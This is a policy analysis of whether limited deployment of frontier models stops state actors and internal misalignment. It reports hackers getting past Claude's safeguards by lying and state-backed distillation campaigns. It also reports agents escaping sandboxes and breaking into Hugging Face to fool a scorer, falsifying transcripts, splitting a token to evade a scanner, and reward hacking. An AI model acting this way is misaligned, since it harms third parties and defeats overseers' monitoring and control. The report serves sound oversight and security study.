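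All these controls are weakest against a patient employee who knows how they work. Such an employee can keep requests within the normal range, learn which activity goes unrecorded and wait for a colleague to approve something carelessly. Anthropic designed its security for model weights to stop criminals, hacktivists and corporate spies. It explicitly excludes sophisticated insiders from that aim and says no developer of the most advanced models can yet stop them.

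## Does limited deployment stop states or the theft of the model?

Limited deployment can delay a state's access to a restricted model's abilities, but it probably can't stop a capable state from getting them eventually. A state can apply for access through a front company, train its own model on the restricted model's answers, steal the weights, or build an equally capable model independently. Some states don't need to do any of this, because the developer approves their agencies as users.

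By limiting who gets an account, a developer can obstruct actors who apply for access or copy a model's answers, but not those who steal the model or build their own, since they don't need an account.

### Getting an account

State-backed hackers have already used models that anyone can buy. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports that in mid-September 2025 a Chinese state-sponsored group, which the company calls GTG-1002, was using Claude to attack about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. Claude carried out 80% to 90% of the operation on its own, according to *Anthropic Disrupts First Documented Case of Large-Scale AI-Orchestrated Cyberattack*, a summary by the law firm Paul, Weiss.

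The group got past Claude's safeguards by claiming to be a cybersecurity firm doing defensive tests. That lie takes only a sentence on an open service, but to get Anthropic's Red Team Access, the group would have had to sustain it through checks on its business, staff and recent client work.

A Russian espionage group that Anthropic calls GTG-20006 used Claude in nearly every part of its work. Its AI agents chose and registered web addresses for phishing, sent the emails and ran parts of the intrusions. When a security product detected the group's malware, the agents rewrote it until the product no longer recognised it. The group targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. It stole the complete software development kit for a drone's vision system and more than 300,000 identity records from a government authority in North Africa. Anthropic says its attribution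 is consistent with public reports linking the group to the Russian hacking operation Midnight Blizzard.

Both campaigns used models already sold to the public, so they provide little direct evidence about restricted ones. But they show that skilled state hackers want access to American models, so keeping a stronger one from them would hinder them somewhat.

An intelligence agency could still apply through a front company, and hiding who owns a company is fairly easy. Anthropic says that the Chinese AI developer MiniMax ran a service reselling American models through a shell company with no obvious link to MiniMax. Some Chinese technology companies set up new, unrestricted subsidiaries within weeks of earlier US trade restrictions, according to Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* (2026). The one-year rule for small firms would not stop an agency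 that had kept a front company in reserve.

Vetting also means that a state loses more if it is detected. If a developer exposes a front company that took a year to prepare, the agency behind it loses the company, the cover of the people who worked there and perhaps other operations that relied on the same identities. This gives the agency reason to use the model sparingly, which would reduce the harm even if the developer never caught it.

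The reviewer may have trouble recognising a state actor. The group from Hunan described earlier, which included two students, ran 13 AI agents that collected material matching a state's intelligence priorities, including US military contract notices. Yet all of its hands-on intrusions hit targets inside China. Anthropic calls the operation espionage, but its account does not show whether the students worked for the government, hoped to sell to it or were building a portfolio.

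Some government users have reached Claude without applying for access or knowing they were using it. Anthropic found that the Chinese developer Moonshot had been secretly forwarding some of its customers' requests to Claude and passing back the answers. One customer, probably affiliated with the Chinese military, asked what he thought was Moonshot's own model to analyse surveillance footage of a particular person. DeepSeek did the same with requests from someone handling data for an agency of Russia's defence ministry. Both companies used accounts for generally available models. To relay requests to a restricted model, they would have needed an approved customer's access.

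### Copying a model through its answers

A developer that can't get another model's weights can still copy some of what the model does through distillation. It sends the model a large number of requests, saves the answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. Developers also routinely distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions.

The most valuable answers include the model's reasoning, so Anthropic tries to hide it. Its service instead returns a coded reference that later requests can use to look it up. Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek saved these references, opened new sessions and got Claude to turn them back into text. Alibaba used a simpler method. It added a fixed instruction to each request that made Claude write out its reasoning before answering.

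In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax was responsible for over 13 million of them. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

The companies reached Claude through proxy services, which resell access to people in countries where Anthropic does not offer it. One service controlled more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with requests from unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned accounts, others replaced them within hours, as Just Security notes.

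Anthropic later reported larger numbers. In a June letter to two US senators, it attributed 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June to operators affiliated with Alibaba (Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic, fighting lawsuits over alleged copying of song lyrics, accuses Alibaba* (2026)). The figure in its September threat report was 151 million for May to July. The two periods overlap, so the figures can't be added.

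| Developer | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Z.ai | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | 20,000 |

These are companies rather than government agencies, and the figures don't show that any government ordered the campaigns. But a state can benefit from distillation if it uses the resulting models. Just Security cites dozens of Chinese military contracts for systems built on DeepSeek's models.

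A spokesperson for China's Ministry of Commerce called the accusations groundless and said that developers everywhere, including American ones, use distillation, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times. The newspaper covered the June letter in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026). Alibaba had not answered its request for comment by then. The article quotes Tian Feng, a former dean of a research institute at SenseTime, who called the accusations an attempt to "kick away the ladder". Anthropic also accused SenseTime in September.

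What matters for vetting is whether these companies used fraudulent accounts, and the fact that distillation is common doesn't settle that. Anthropic's evidence comes from its own records, such as account data that matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, and Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses. But OpenAI and Google have reported similar campaigns, and on 8 September the FBI and other American agencies named six Chinese developers in a joint alert, according to Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026).

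Just Security points out that outsiders can't easily measure how much the copying helped, which probably varies with the ability copied and how well the developer uses the data. Anthropic says its own research found large gains from fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected. It also found that distillation can pass on dangerous biological or hacking abilities even when the exchanges contain little about either subject.

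### The case involving Fable

Only one distillation case appears to involve Anthropic's most capable models. Z.ai, also called Zhipu, tried to copy Fable's hacking abilities before releasing GLM-5.3. Fable was on general sale, so Z.ai did not have to get past an access programme. Anthropic does not explain how Z.ai obtained its Fable accounts. In a separate campaign against Claude Opus 4.8, Z.ai rotated through 273 fraudulent accounts.

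Z.ai gave up on copying Fable's answers because the model's safeguards made them less useful. It switched to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model. Anthropic says Z.ai employees chose these models specifically because they thought these models had weaker safeguards. Filters rather than vetting protected Fable, and they didn't stop Z.ai from releasing a model that came close to Mythos Preview at writing exploits, although nobody outside the company knows how much of that ability came from distillation.

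Anthropic has seen no attempts to distil the Mythos models, and their short list of approved users should make large campaigns much harder. At its peak, Alibaba's campaign sent nearly 3 million requests a day through more than 3,500 accounts, or about 860 per account. A front company with the 75 users that Anthropic allows in its Red Team tier, each sending 860 requests a day, would need more than six years to send 151 million requests.

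DeepSeek's campaign in the February report was small, at about 150,000 exchanges, and the same front company could complete one that size in under three days. Automated penetration testing also produces many requests, so a few days of heavy use might not look suspicious. Limiting users therefore protects a model well against bulk copying, but an approved user could probably collect examples of one narrow skill.

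The restricted model may also have a publicly available version. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the public Fable 5 and the restricted Mythos 5 share the same underlying model but have different safeguards. Anyone with a Fable account who distils the model gets little direct help with hacking, but can still copy much of the general reasoning that Mythos 5 uses for hacking.

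### Stealing the weights

Limiting who can use a model does little to protect its weights from theft, because they are on the developer's servers no matter how few users there are. A state that steals the weights gets everything that vetting is meant to withhold, with no filters, logs or bans.

RAND's 2024 study of weight theft defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, which correspond to its five categories of attack. A developer at SL3 can probably stop a criminal syndicate. One at SL4 can probably stop a standard operation by a leading cyber power, and one at SL5 could plausibly stop most top-priority operations by the most capable states. RAND judged that nobody could yet reach SL5 and that reaching it would probably require help from national security agencies.

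The study also lists 38 ways to steal weights. An attacker can exploit a flaw in the developer's software, steal an employee's password, tamper with equipment before delivery, break into a building, or bribe or threaten someone who works there. Few of the 38 require the attacker to be a customer. Limited deployment mainly removes attacks that start from a user's account, such as sending the model a request that makes its server run the attacker's code.

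A state needs only one route to stealing the model to work, so closing a few of many makes little difference. Suppose it can try 38 independent routes, each with a 2% chance of success. The chance that at least one works is 54%, and if limiting users closes three of them, it falls only to 51%. These numbers are invented, and real routes are not independent, since one good defence can block several.

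Limited deployment may also make theft more attractive. A state can get much of the value of a publicly available model through ordinary accounts, so stealing it adds only freedom from safeguards and monitoring. If access is restricted, theft may be the quickest way to use the model at all. If the state in the example therefore tries harder and raises its chance of success on each of the remaining 35 routes from 2% to 2.5%, its overall chance of stealing the model becomes 59%, higher than before the developer limited access.

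A model with few users needs fewer servers. Anthropic sells Fable 5 through Amazon, Google and Microsoft as well as directly, which presumably means more copies of the weights in more data centres. RAND recommends keeping copies of weights in a few closely monitored systems and letting fewer people access them. This is easier for a developer with 200 customers than for one with millions. But that advantage disappears if the developer also sells a public version built on the same model. A thief who took Fable 5's weights would presumably have most of what makes Mythos 5 dangerous.

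Anthropic has not claimed that it could stop a determined state. Its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) security standard, which it started applying to its strongest models in May 2025, covers state hackers who attack many targets indiscriminately, but not states that target Anthropic specifically, by inventing new methods of attack or recruiting its employees. The company's August 2026 risk report still excluded sophisticated insiders.

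These limits matter because a state can combine different ways of stealing the model. An agency that cannot break into the servers can look for an employee who is in debt or has relatives in the state's territory.

A thief also needs somewhere to run the model, and the most capable models require large numbers of advanced chips. A leading state can supply its own, but a small one may have to rent them. Any thief who rents chips risks being noticed by the data centre's owner.

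### Building a comparable model

Limited deployment has the least effect on a state whose own companies can build a similar model. According to Just Security, Chinese models have trailed the leading American ones by about seven months on average since 2023. If that lag held for a restricted model, vetting could keep its abilities from China for at most about seven months, even if vetting blocked every front company and nobody stole the model.

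Limited computing power probably constrains this route more than limited access to rival models does. A Federal Reserve analysis from October 2025 estimated that the United States had about 74% of the world's high-end AI computing capacity and China about 14%. A senior US official claimed in February 2026 that DeepSeek had trained its latest model on smuggled Nvidia chips, and Chinese developers have also used data centres in South-East Asia. Chip controls therefore affect this route much more directly than a developer's choice of customers does.

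Access restrictions matter to the extent that a developer relies on distillation to keep up. If a Chinese company has made some of its progress by training on Claude's answers, withholding the newest Claude should slow it down. The lag would then depend partly on how easily Chinese companies can copy American models, and it could lengthen if copying became harder. Nobody has measured the size of this effect.

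Most states have no company capable of building such a model. They can use an ally's model or, like an amateur, wait for an open-weight one. They are also the states most likely to need an account, although one with a capable hacking agency may find it easier to steal a model than to develop its own AI industry.

### Governments that developers approve

Vetting also deliberately admits some states. The US government was among the roughly 200 organisations with access to Mythos Preview (Constantin, *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order*, 2026). OpenAI gives unrestricted access to its hacking models to vetted security researchers and corporate and government partners (Axios, *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*, 2026). Anthropic has promised American agencies expanded early access to models that advance abilities relevant to national security,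 so that the agencies can test the models and their safeguards before release.

Governments have good reasons to want access to the model. They defend important networks, and their evaluators can test dangerous abilities that a company may lack the classified knowledge to assess. But government agencies also conduct espionage and cyberattacks. If an approved agency breaks into a foreign ministry's network, that ministry will see the agency as a threat actor.

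Checking identity doesn't help when a developer and a government customer disagree over which uses are acceptable, because the developer already knows who the user is. Early in 2026, Anthropic refused to let the US military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the government put the company on a national security blacklist, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Anthropic still served some government customers, and in September it added Fable 5.1 to its service for them while its legal fight with the Pentagon continued (FedScoop's *Anthropic adds Fable 5.1 to Claude for Government* (2026)).

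A developer can turn away a foreign agency fairly easily, but its own government can retaliate if refused and can influence who else gets access. In June 2026, after a request from the US government, OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 only to a small set of approved customers (Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026)). Mayer Brown's legal analysis, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), describes what is evidently the same release and quotes the developer as saying it had told the government about the partners' participation.

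### The June 2026 ban on foreign nationals

The US government took a much broader approach to foreign states when it restricted access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 by nationality. Anthropic released both models on 9 June 2026, Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a small number of Glasswing partners. Three days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered the company to get a licence before giving either model to any foreign national anywhere in the world, including those who worked for Anthropic in the United States.

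Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone, including Americans.

According to Reuters, which saw the letter, Lutnick feared that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could obtain the models. The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. They had prompted the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw.

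Anthropic tested whether the bypass that Amazon reported gave an attacker anything new. It says that less capable models, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese developer Moonshot, found the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tried could write the same exploit code. If so, Chinese intelligence could have got the same help from a Chinese model. Anthropic stood to benefit from this result, although it says that researchers at CAISI, part of the Commerce Department, agreed that Fable's safeguards were extremely strong. The finding also covers only this bypass, so it doesn't rule out a worse one.

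A nationality rule is a crude way to keep out spies, even when a developer can enforce it. Suppose a model has 60 million foreign users, 1,000 of whom work for hostile intelligence agencies. A perfect nationality check would exclude 60,000 foreigners for every agent. It would still miss agents who recruit an American, steal an American's account or work through a US-registered company.

Allies also lost access. Constantin reports that the order cut off ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, while the American companies Dragos and Cisco kept access to the earlier Mythos Preview. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the government to lift the restrictions. A customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing that the government had exceeded its legal authority.

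That argument has some support. Mayer Brown notes that the Commerce Department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely did not count as exporting it. It also notes that Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access. Requiring a licence for every foreigner, regardless of country or purpose, had no precedent. According to S&P Global (2026), the official in charge of export controls later told Congress that no other agencies had formally reviewed the order. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* makes the more basic objection that export controls work only on physical items that can be tracked, such as chips with serial numbers.

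The government soon replaced the nationality rule with one closer to ordinary vetting. On 26 June, a second letter exempted certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Anthropic first restored that model to American organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure. The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 was available to users worldwide again the next day.

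By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also flagged more harmless programming requests. Axios wrote that it remained unclear what, if anything, Anthropic had changed to prevent access by foreign nationals. The order therefore made Fable unavailable to everyone, including foreign intelligence agencies, for nearly three weeks, but it produced no lasting way to distinguish those agencies from other users.

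### How much time does vetting cost a state?

Vetting delays states, even though they have ways around it. They can afford front companies, their agents have real credentials, they can steal the weights, and some can build their own models. But each of these routes takes time, whereas without vetting a state could open an account in minutes.

Limited deployment delays a state only by the time its fastest remaining route takes. The table illustrates this with invented times for a state with a strong AI industry.

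| Route to the model's abilities | Time if anyone can open an account | Time under limited deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Account under a false identity | 1 week | 12 months |
| Distillation | 4 months | 18 months |
| Theft of the weights | 12 months | 12 months |
| Its own model of equal ability | 7 months | 7 months |

Limited deployment delays this state's access from one week to seven months, even though it has no effect on theft or independent development. Making the front-company route take two years instead of one would not delay the state further, because it would already have its own model. If the restrictions led the state to give theft a higher priority and succeed in five months, it would get access after five months instead of seven.

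The evidence suggests that states and the companies close to them care about access. GTG-20006 came from a country with experienced hackers, yet it built much of its operation around Claude. Alibaba's operators ran thousands of fraudulent accounts and switched to a second pool when Anthropic banned the first. They would have had little reason to go to this trouble if substitutes were just as good. Z.ai also changed course when Fable's safeguards hindered it, which suggests that obstacles make some difference.

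But Z.ai moved to another model instead of stopping. A state excluded from Mythos can still use public models, as GTG-20006 did, so a seven-month delay withholds only Mythos's extra ability. That ability may help a skilled agency only modestly in most operations, though a few new exploits against well-defended software could matter a great deal.

The estimate is also least reliable for the best-prepared states. An intelligence agency that bought a small security firm years ago, or has a spy at an approved company, could start using a restricted model about as soon as legitimate customers do.

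## Why does limiting users do little about misaligned behaviour inside the developer?

Limiting users does little about misaligned behaviour inside the developer because the harm starts with the model rather than the user. Even if vetting shows that a user is honest, the model can do harm while trying to finish an ordinary task for them. The developer's staff also run the model before any outsider can apply for access, often with wide permissions and fewer safeguards. The model could then attack another company, whether or not that company ever had an account.

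### What a model does before release

A developer trains a model partly by having it attempt many tasks and rewarding successful attempts. It then tests what the model can do, and its staff use the model to write code, generate training data and run experiments. Much of this happens before the developer decides which customers to approve.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview reports that staff began using an early version on 24 February, six weeks before Anthropic announced the release to partners. Anthropic was worried that the model might damage its internal systems, so for the first time it spent 24 hours reviewing a model's alignment before allowing widespread internal use. Vetting partners in April could not affect what the model did inside Anthropic during the preceding six weeks.

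Some models have no outside users to vet. In August 2026 Anthropic said it did not plan to release an internal model called "Model 2", which appeared to be more powerful than Mythos, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the same announcement, describes Model 2 as only somewhat more capable than Mythos 5.

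Safeguards are often weaker inside the company, sometimes for good reasons. A developer that wants to know how well a model can hack has to switch off the filters that would stop it from trying. Staff who want a model to improve the company's software have to give it access to that software.

Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, argued in *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) that the most advanced models will run first inside the companies that build them. The paper found that rules for this stage appeared to be absent, and it had two main concerns. A company might use a misaligned model for AI research, where the model could influence its successors until people lost control of them. Or a small group with exclusive use of a very capable model might gain great power without anyone outside noticing. Limited deployment does not prevent the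 loss of control, and it could make the concentration of power worse by giving fewer people access to the model.

Some laws now address internal use. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks from using their own models internally, and to send summaries of their risk assessments to the state. It mainly requires disclosure and leaves the company to decide what permissions to give a model. The European Union's AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, so it is less clear how far the Act covers a model that stays in-house.

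### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well two of its models could hack. In the test, ExploitGym, a model must turn a vulnerability into a working attack and retrieve a piece of hidden data, called a flag, to prove it succeeded. OpenAI ran the models as agents, which work through a task on their own using tools such as a command line. Each agent had its own sandbox, a closed environment intended to cut it off from the internet and from other agents. OpenAI had switched off the filters that block customers' hacking requests in order to measure the models' full ability.

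One of the models was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also sells. The other, a research model trained to be highly persistent, did most of the hacking. This second model's deployment was very limited. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, only a small number of staff used it, and the company did not intend to release it.

The agents could install software through a shared internal service. They found they could also use it to leave messages for one another, and they exploited flaws in it to reach the internet. There they found login credentials that Hugging Face users had accidentally exposed. Between 11 and 13 July, agents used these credentials, along with flaws in Hugging Face's systems, to run their own code on 41 of its production workers, which process datasets. They also copied four private code repositories. Within 13 hours of first running code on a single worker, they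 had administrator access to several of the company's computing clusters.

Restricting who may use a model does not limit how many copies those people run. When a few staff can start a very large number of agents, a tendency that shows up in only a small proportion of runs can still cause a serious incident. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimated that about 1,200 agents used the main message board and about 700 of them joined the attack. They posted more than 70,000 messages and files. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so most of them never took part.

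### Why the agents attacked

Early reports said the agents were looking for the answers to the test. Fortune (2026) reported that they were searching Hugging Face's datasets, and OpenAI's technical report also describes them as trying to find solutions online.

METR reached a different conclusion after reading the agents' messages and reasoning. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to generate the correct flag for any task. But they believed the automated scorer would read the record of their work and reject a flag obtained by cheating. METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, so that they could fool it. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never built such a check, so the agents could have submitted their flags and passed without attacking anyone.

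METR's account is more detailed, but it has limits. Two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems, spent six days at OpenAI. They had about 1,300 very long transcripts and relied heavily on AI agents to analyse them, though they say these agents are often unreliable. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the published version, although METR says the text notes every important removal. The counts of agents and messages are therefore approximate, and the motive is METR's best interpretation of many agents that may not all have had the same motive.

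On either account, the agents were trying to pass a test rather than damage Hugging Face. Hugging Face's chief executive said he strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent either. Vetting is meant to detect malicious intent, which was absent in this case.

Accident and misalignment both contributed. The test's designers had unintentionally included some impossible tasks. No model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22%), but these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. The flaws in the sandbox were also a mistake. But METR found that agents joined the attack even though they recognised that it was outside their assigned task, which is hard to explain as a misunderstanding.

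OpenAI traced part of this behaviour to training. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It exploited a flaw to access the original, copied it and received the reward. OpenAI's later review found that attempts to probe off-limits systems became more common over part of the research model's training. So the model had acquired some of the dangerous tendency before anyone could decide who should have access to the model.

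### What OpenAI noticed, and when

Agents had been getting round the sandbox for weeks before the break-in. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says that OpenAI missed several warning signs and failed to act on them, and the company's own chronology supports this.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet through the shared service. Around this time, an OpenAI team sees an agent using a message board and going online without permission. |
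| 27 June | A monitoring tool detects agents scanning the research network. On-call staff advise that the test need not stop. |
| 5 July | After the shared service crashes, staff discover that agents had taken administrator control of it. They shut it down and rebuild it. |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its hacking tests. |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again. |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face. |
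| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing who was responsible. |
| 19 July | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to unusual activity on its own systems. |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack, informs Hugging Face and stops the tests. |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces its role publicly. |

Hugging Face caught the attack and reported it to law enforcement before OpenAI knew about it, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI began its investigation after an alert from a separate incident, in which agents were attacking OpenAI's own infrastructure. Keeping a model in-house lets a developer watch it closely, but someone still has to recognise what an alert means.

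GPT-5.6 Sol would probably have behaved more safely for customers than it did in the staff test. After the incident, OpenAI measured how often models tried to compromise systems during ExploitGym. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the models ran with ChatGPT's instructions and software. OpenAI has a commercial interest in showing that its products are safe, and it calls some of these experiments preliminary. Still, the result suggests that the number of people with access can be a poor guide to risk, because the staff-only test had the fewest users and, by OpenAI's measure, the most dangerous agents.

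### OpenAI's long-horizon model

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a milder incident that also began in internal use. The model involved was built to work on its own for very long periods and had disproved a well-known mathematical conjecture. A limited group inside the company was using it under monitoring.

In one internal test, the model worked on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told the model to post its results only to Slack, the messaging service the company uses, but the contest's instructions said to submit them on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. Earlier models had given up at the sandbox, but this one spent an hour finding a way out and then posted its results publicly.

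OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other contestants had already seen the technique and used it in record-breaking entries. The episode did little harm and may even have helped the contest. But as in the break-in at Hugging Face, a model in limited internal use treated a security barrier as an obstacle to its task, and people outside the company were affected.

In another case, the model tried to retrieve other systems' private solutions to a problem. A scanner blocked it for using a login token, a piece of text that proves a program's identity. The model split the token into two disguised fragments and rejoined them later, so the scanner never processed the whole token. It openly wrote that it was doing this to avoid the scanner. Each step might have looked harmless alone, so a control that checks steps one at a time could easily miss the purpose of the sequence.

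### The case for keeping the circle small

OpenAI draws an optimistic lesson from the long-horizon model. Because few people were using it and the company was monitoring them, staff noticed the problem and paused access. They turned the failures into new tests, trained the model to remember its instructions for longer, and added a monitor that follows the whole session and can stop it. OpenAI then restored limited access and, several weeks later, had seen no serious attempt to get round the new safeguards.

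This is good evidence that limited use can reduce misalignment risk. If OpenAI had released the same model to millions of people, it would have had far more sessions to check and many more places where things could go wrong. Public users also connect models to email accounts, company databases and payment systems, where a misaligned model could do damage without having to break in.

A model is also easier to withdraw when no customers depend on it. On 25 July OpenAI stopped all training and use of the research model behind the Hugging Face attack, and of models derived from it. No customer's business relied on any of these models. A company may hesitate longer before shutting down a product that hospitals and banks use every day.

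These advantages help only if the developer uses them. OpenAI published its account of the long-horizon model on 20 July, the same day it linked its agents to the attack on Hugging Face. Until then, it had monitored models' written reasoning mainly when staff used models to write code, and much less during training and testing. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. Better monitoring of the same few users might therefore have prevented the attack, but further limits on outside access could not have, because there were already no outside users.

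Limiting use may also delay the discovery of rare faults, because fewer users means fewer chances to observe them. Anthropic partly bases its confidence in earlier models on the large number of people who used them. If those models had been pursuing harmful goals of their own, the company would have expected to see warning signs.

### How Anthropic judged Mythos Preview

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) shows how much a developer thinks limited release reduces the risk from misalignment. It covers whether Mythos Preview might use its access within a powerful organisation to tamper with systems or decisions in ways that make a later disaster more likely, but not misuse or honest mistakes.

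Anthropic decided that withholding the model from the public had reduced the risks from external use so much that the assessment need not consider them. Its earlier report on Claude Opus 4.6, which was on general sale, had examined eight ways in which a model could cause such harm, according to a review by METR (2026). Two of them took place outside Anthropic: sabotaging research at other AI developers and sabotaging decisions in major governments. The Mythos Preview assessment drops both and keeps the other six:

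- doing consistently poor work on safety research;
- sabotaging selected pieces of safety research;
- planting hidden weaknesses in code for later models to exploit;
- corrupting the training data of later models;
- copying its own weights to an outside computer and running there;
- running unmonitored on Anthropic's own computers.

Removing two of the eight pathways reduces the risk, but not necessarily by a quarter, because the pathways are not equally likely or equally harmful. Dropping the pathway through governments also depends on what the approved users do, since they included the US government. Anthropic's terms restrict partners to cybersecurity work, which probably keeps the model away from most policy decisions if the partners comply.

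The six remaining pathways all involve Anthropic's own use of the model. Staff used Mythos Preview extensively for research, training and security, sometimes with little human interaction. The model could not manage access controls, but Anthropic says it had the opportunity to take most of the harmful actions under consideration. The company therefore could not rule out any of the pathways by restricting permissions. Instead, it relied on evidence that the model was unlikely to attempt such actions, and on monitoring and security that would probably catch the model if it did.

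Anthropic concluded that the overall risk from Mythos Preview was "very low, but higher than for previous models". Those previous models included Opus 4.6, which anyone could use. Mythos Preview had far fewer users, and Anthropic thought it was the best-aligned model it had released, but these advantages did not fully make up for its greater capability and more independent use inside the company.

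In an August report, Anthropic raised its broad estimate of misalignment risk in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents. It said in the same report that it would not release Model 2. These are the company's judgments about its own products, so they deserve some caution. But a developer usually has a commercial interest in understating its internal risks, so an admission that they are rising is more credible.

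### How much exposure does closing public access remove?

As an example with invented numbers, suppose a model does 100 units of work with permissions wide enough to cause harm. It does 60 for the developer's staff, 10 for trusted outsiders and 30 for the public. If every unit carries the same risk, closing public access removes 30% of the exposure.

Internal and trusted use may well be riskier per unit than public use, because those users have wider permissions and fewer filters. If each internal or trusted unit carries twice the risk of a public one, total exposure is 60 × 2 + 10 × 2 + 30 = 170, and closing public access removes 30 of that, about 18%.

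The Hugging Face incident suggests that a small amount of poorly protected work could matter much more. Suppose 10 of the 60 internal units are tests without safeguards, each a hundred times as risky as any other unit. The hundredfold difference comes from OpenAI and may not apply to other kinds of work.

| Assumption about risk per unit | Total exposure | Removed by closing public access |
|---|---|---|
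| The same everywhere | 100 | 30% |
| Internal and trusted use twice as risky | 170 | 18% |
| Ten internal units a hundred times as risky | 1,090 | 3% |

These percentages are upper limits, because they assume that the public's share of the work disappears. A developer short of computing power might use the freed capacity for its own research. In the second row, moving 15 of the 30 public units to internal use would add 30 to the exposure and cancel the benefit.

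The same row can also support the case for limited deployment. If having fewer users let the developer monitor the remaining work well enough to halve its risk per unit, exposure would fall from 170 to 70, a reduction of 59%. Most of that reduction would come from the monitoring, and a developer could get some of it without closing public access.

Exposure also doesn't measure how bad each incident would be. A public user might connect a model to a hospital's network, where a single failure could do more harm than many failures in a sealed test. But an internal failure could affect the training of later models and reach everyone who uses them.

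### Measures that reduce the internal risk

A developer can reduce the remaining exposure by gathering better evidence about alignment, containing the model more securely, or pausing training and use.

Evidence about a model's alignment comes from testing how it behaves when it has an opportunity to do harm, and from reading its reasoning and the record of its actions. This evidence is imperfect, but Anthropic argues that its assessment would probably have found any consistently harmful goals in Mythos Preview. In discussing the reliability of such assessments, Redwood Research suggests that they are not yet critical because models at this level seem unlikely to cause a catastrophe anyway. That is reassuring about Mythos Preview but offers little reassurance about its successors, for which the assessments would matter more.

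Models can also falsify the transcripts of their own actions. METR found that agents in the Hugging Face incident had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, making it appear that they had run a different command. OpenAI says that none of the attempts at falsification it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see, which is hard to reconcile with METR's finding unless the two were describing different records. A developer that relies on transcripts as evidence of good behaviour needs a copy that the model can't alter.

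Containment works even if the alignment evidence turns out to be wrong. OpenAI's sandbox failed partly because so much depended on one shared service, which let agents exchange messages and reach the internet. When staff rebuilt the service on 5 and 6 July, they blocked the routes they knew about, but agents found another within two days. OpenAI has since removed the service from that environment and is adding separate layers of isolation, so that agents that break through one still face the others.

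Even several layers of containment may not hold indefinitely against persistent agents. If each attempt had a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting past every layer, the chance of at least one success in 1,000 independent attempts would be 63%. Agents that share what they learn could do better. Containment therefore works best when a failed attempt triggers an alarm and somebody stops the run before the agents can make many more attempts.

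OpenAI has changed its rules to make such a stop more likely. Staff are now expected to pause an activity if monitoring raises a severe alert and they cannot establish within 30 minutes that it is false. On 27 June, the staff on call connected an alert to the ExploitGym test and let the test continue. Under the new rule, they would have been expected to pause it, because the alert was not false.

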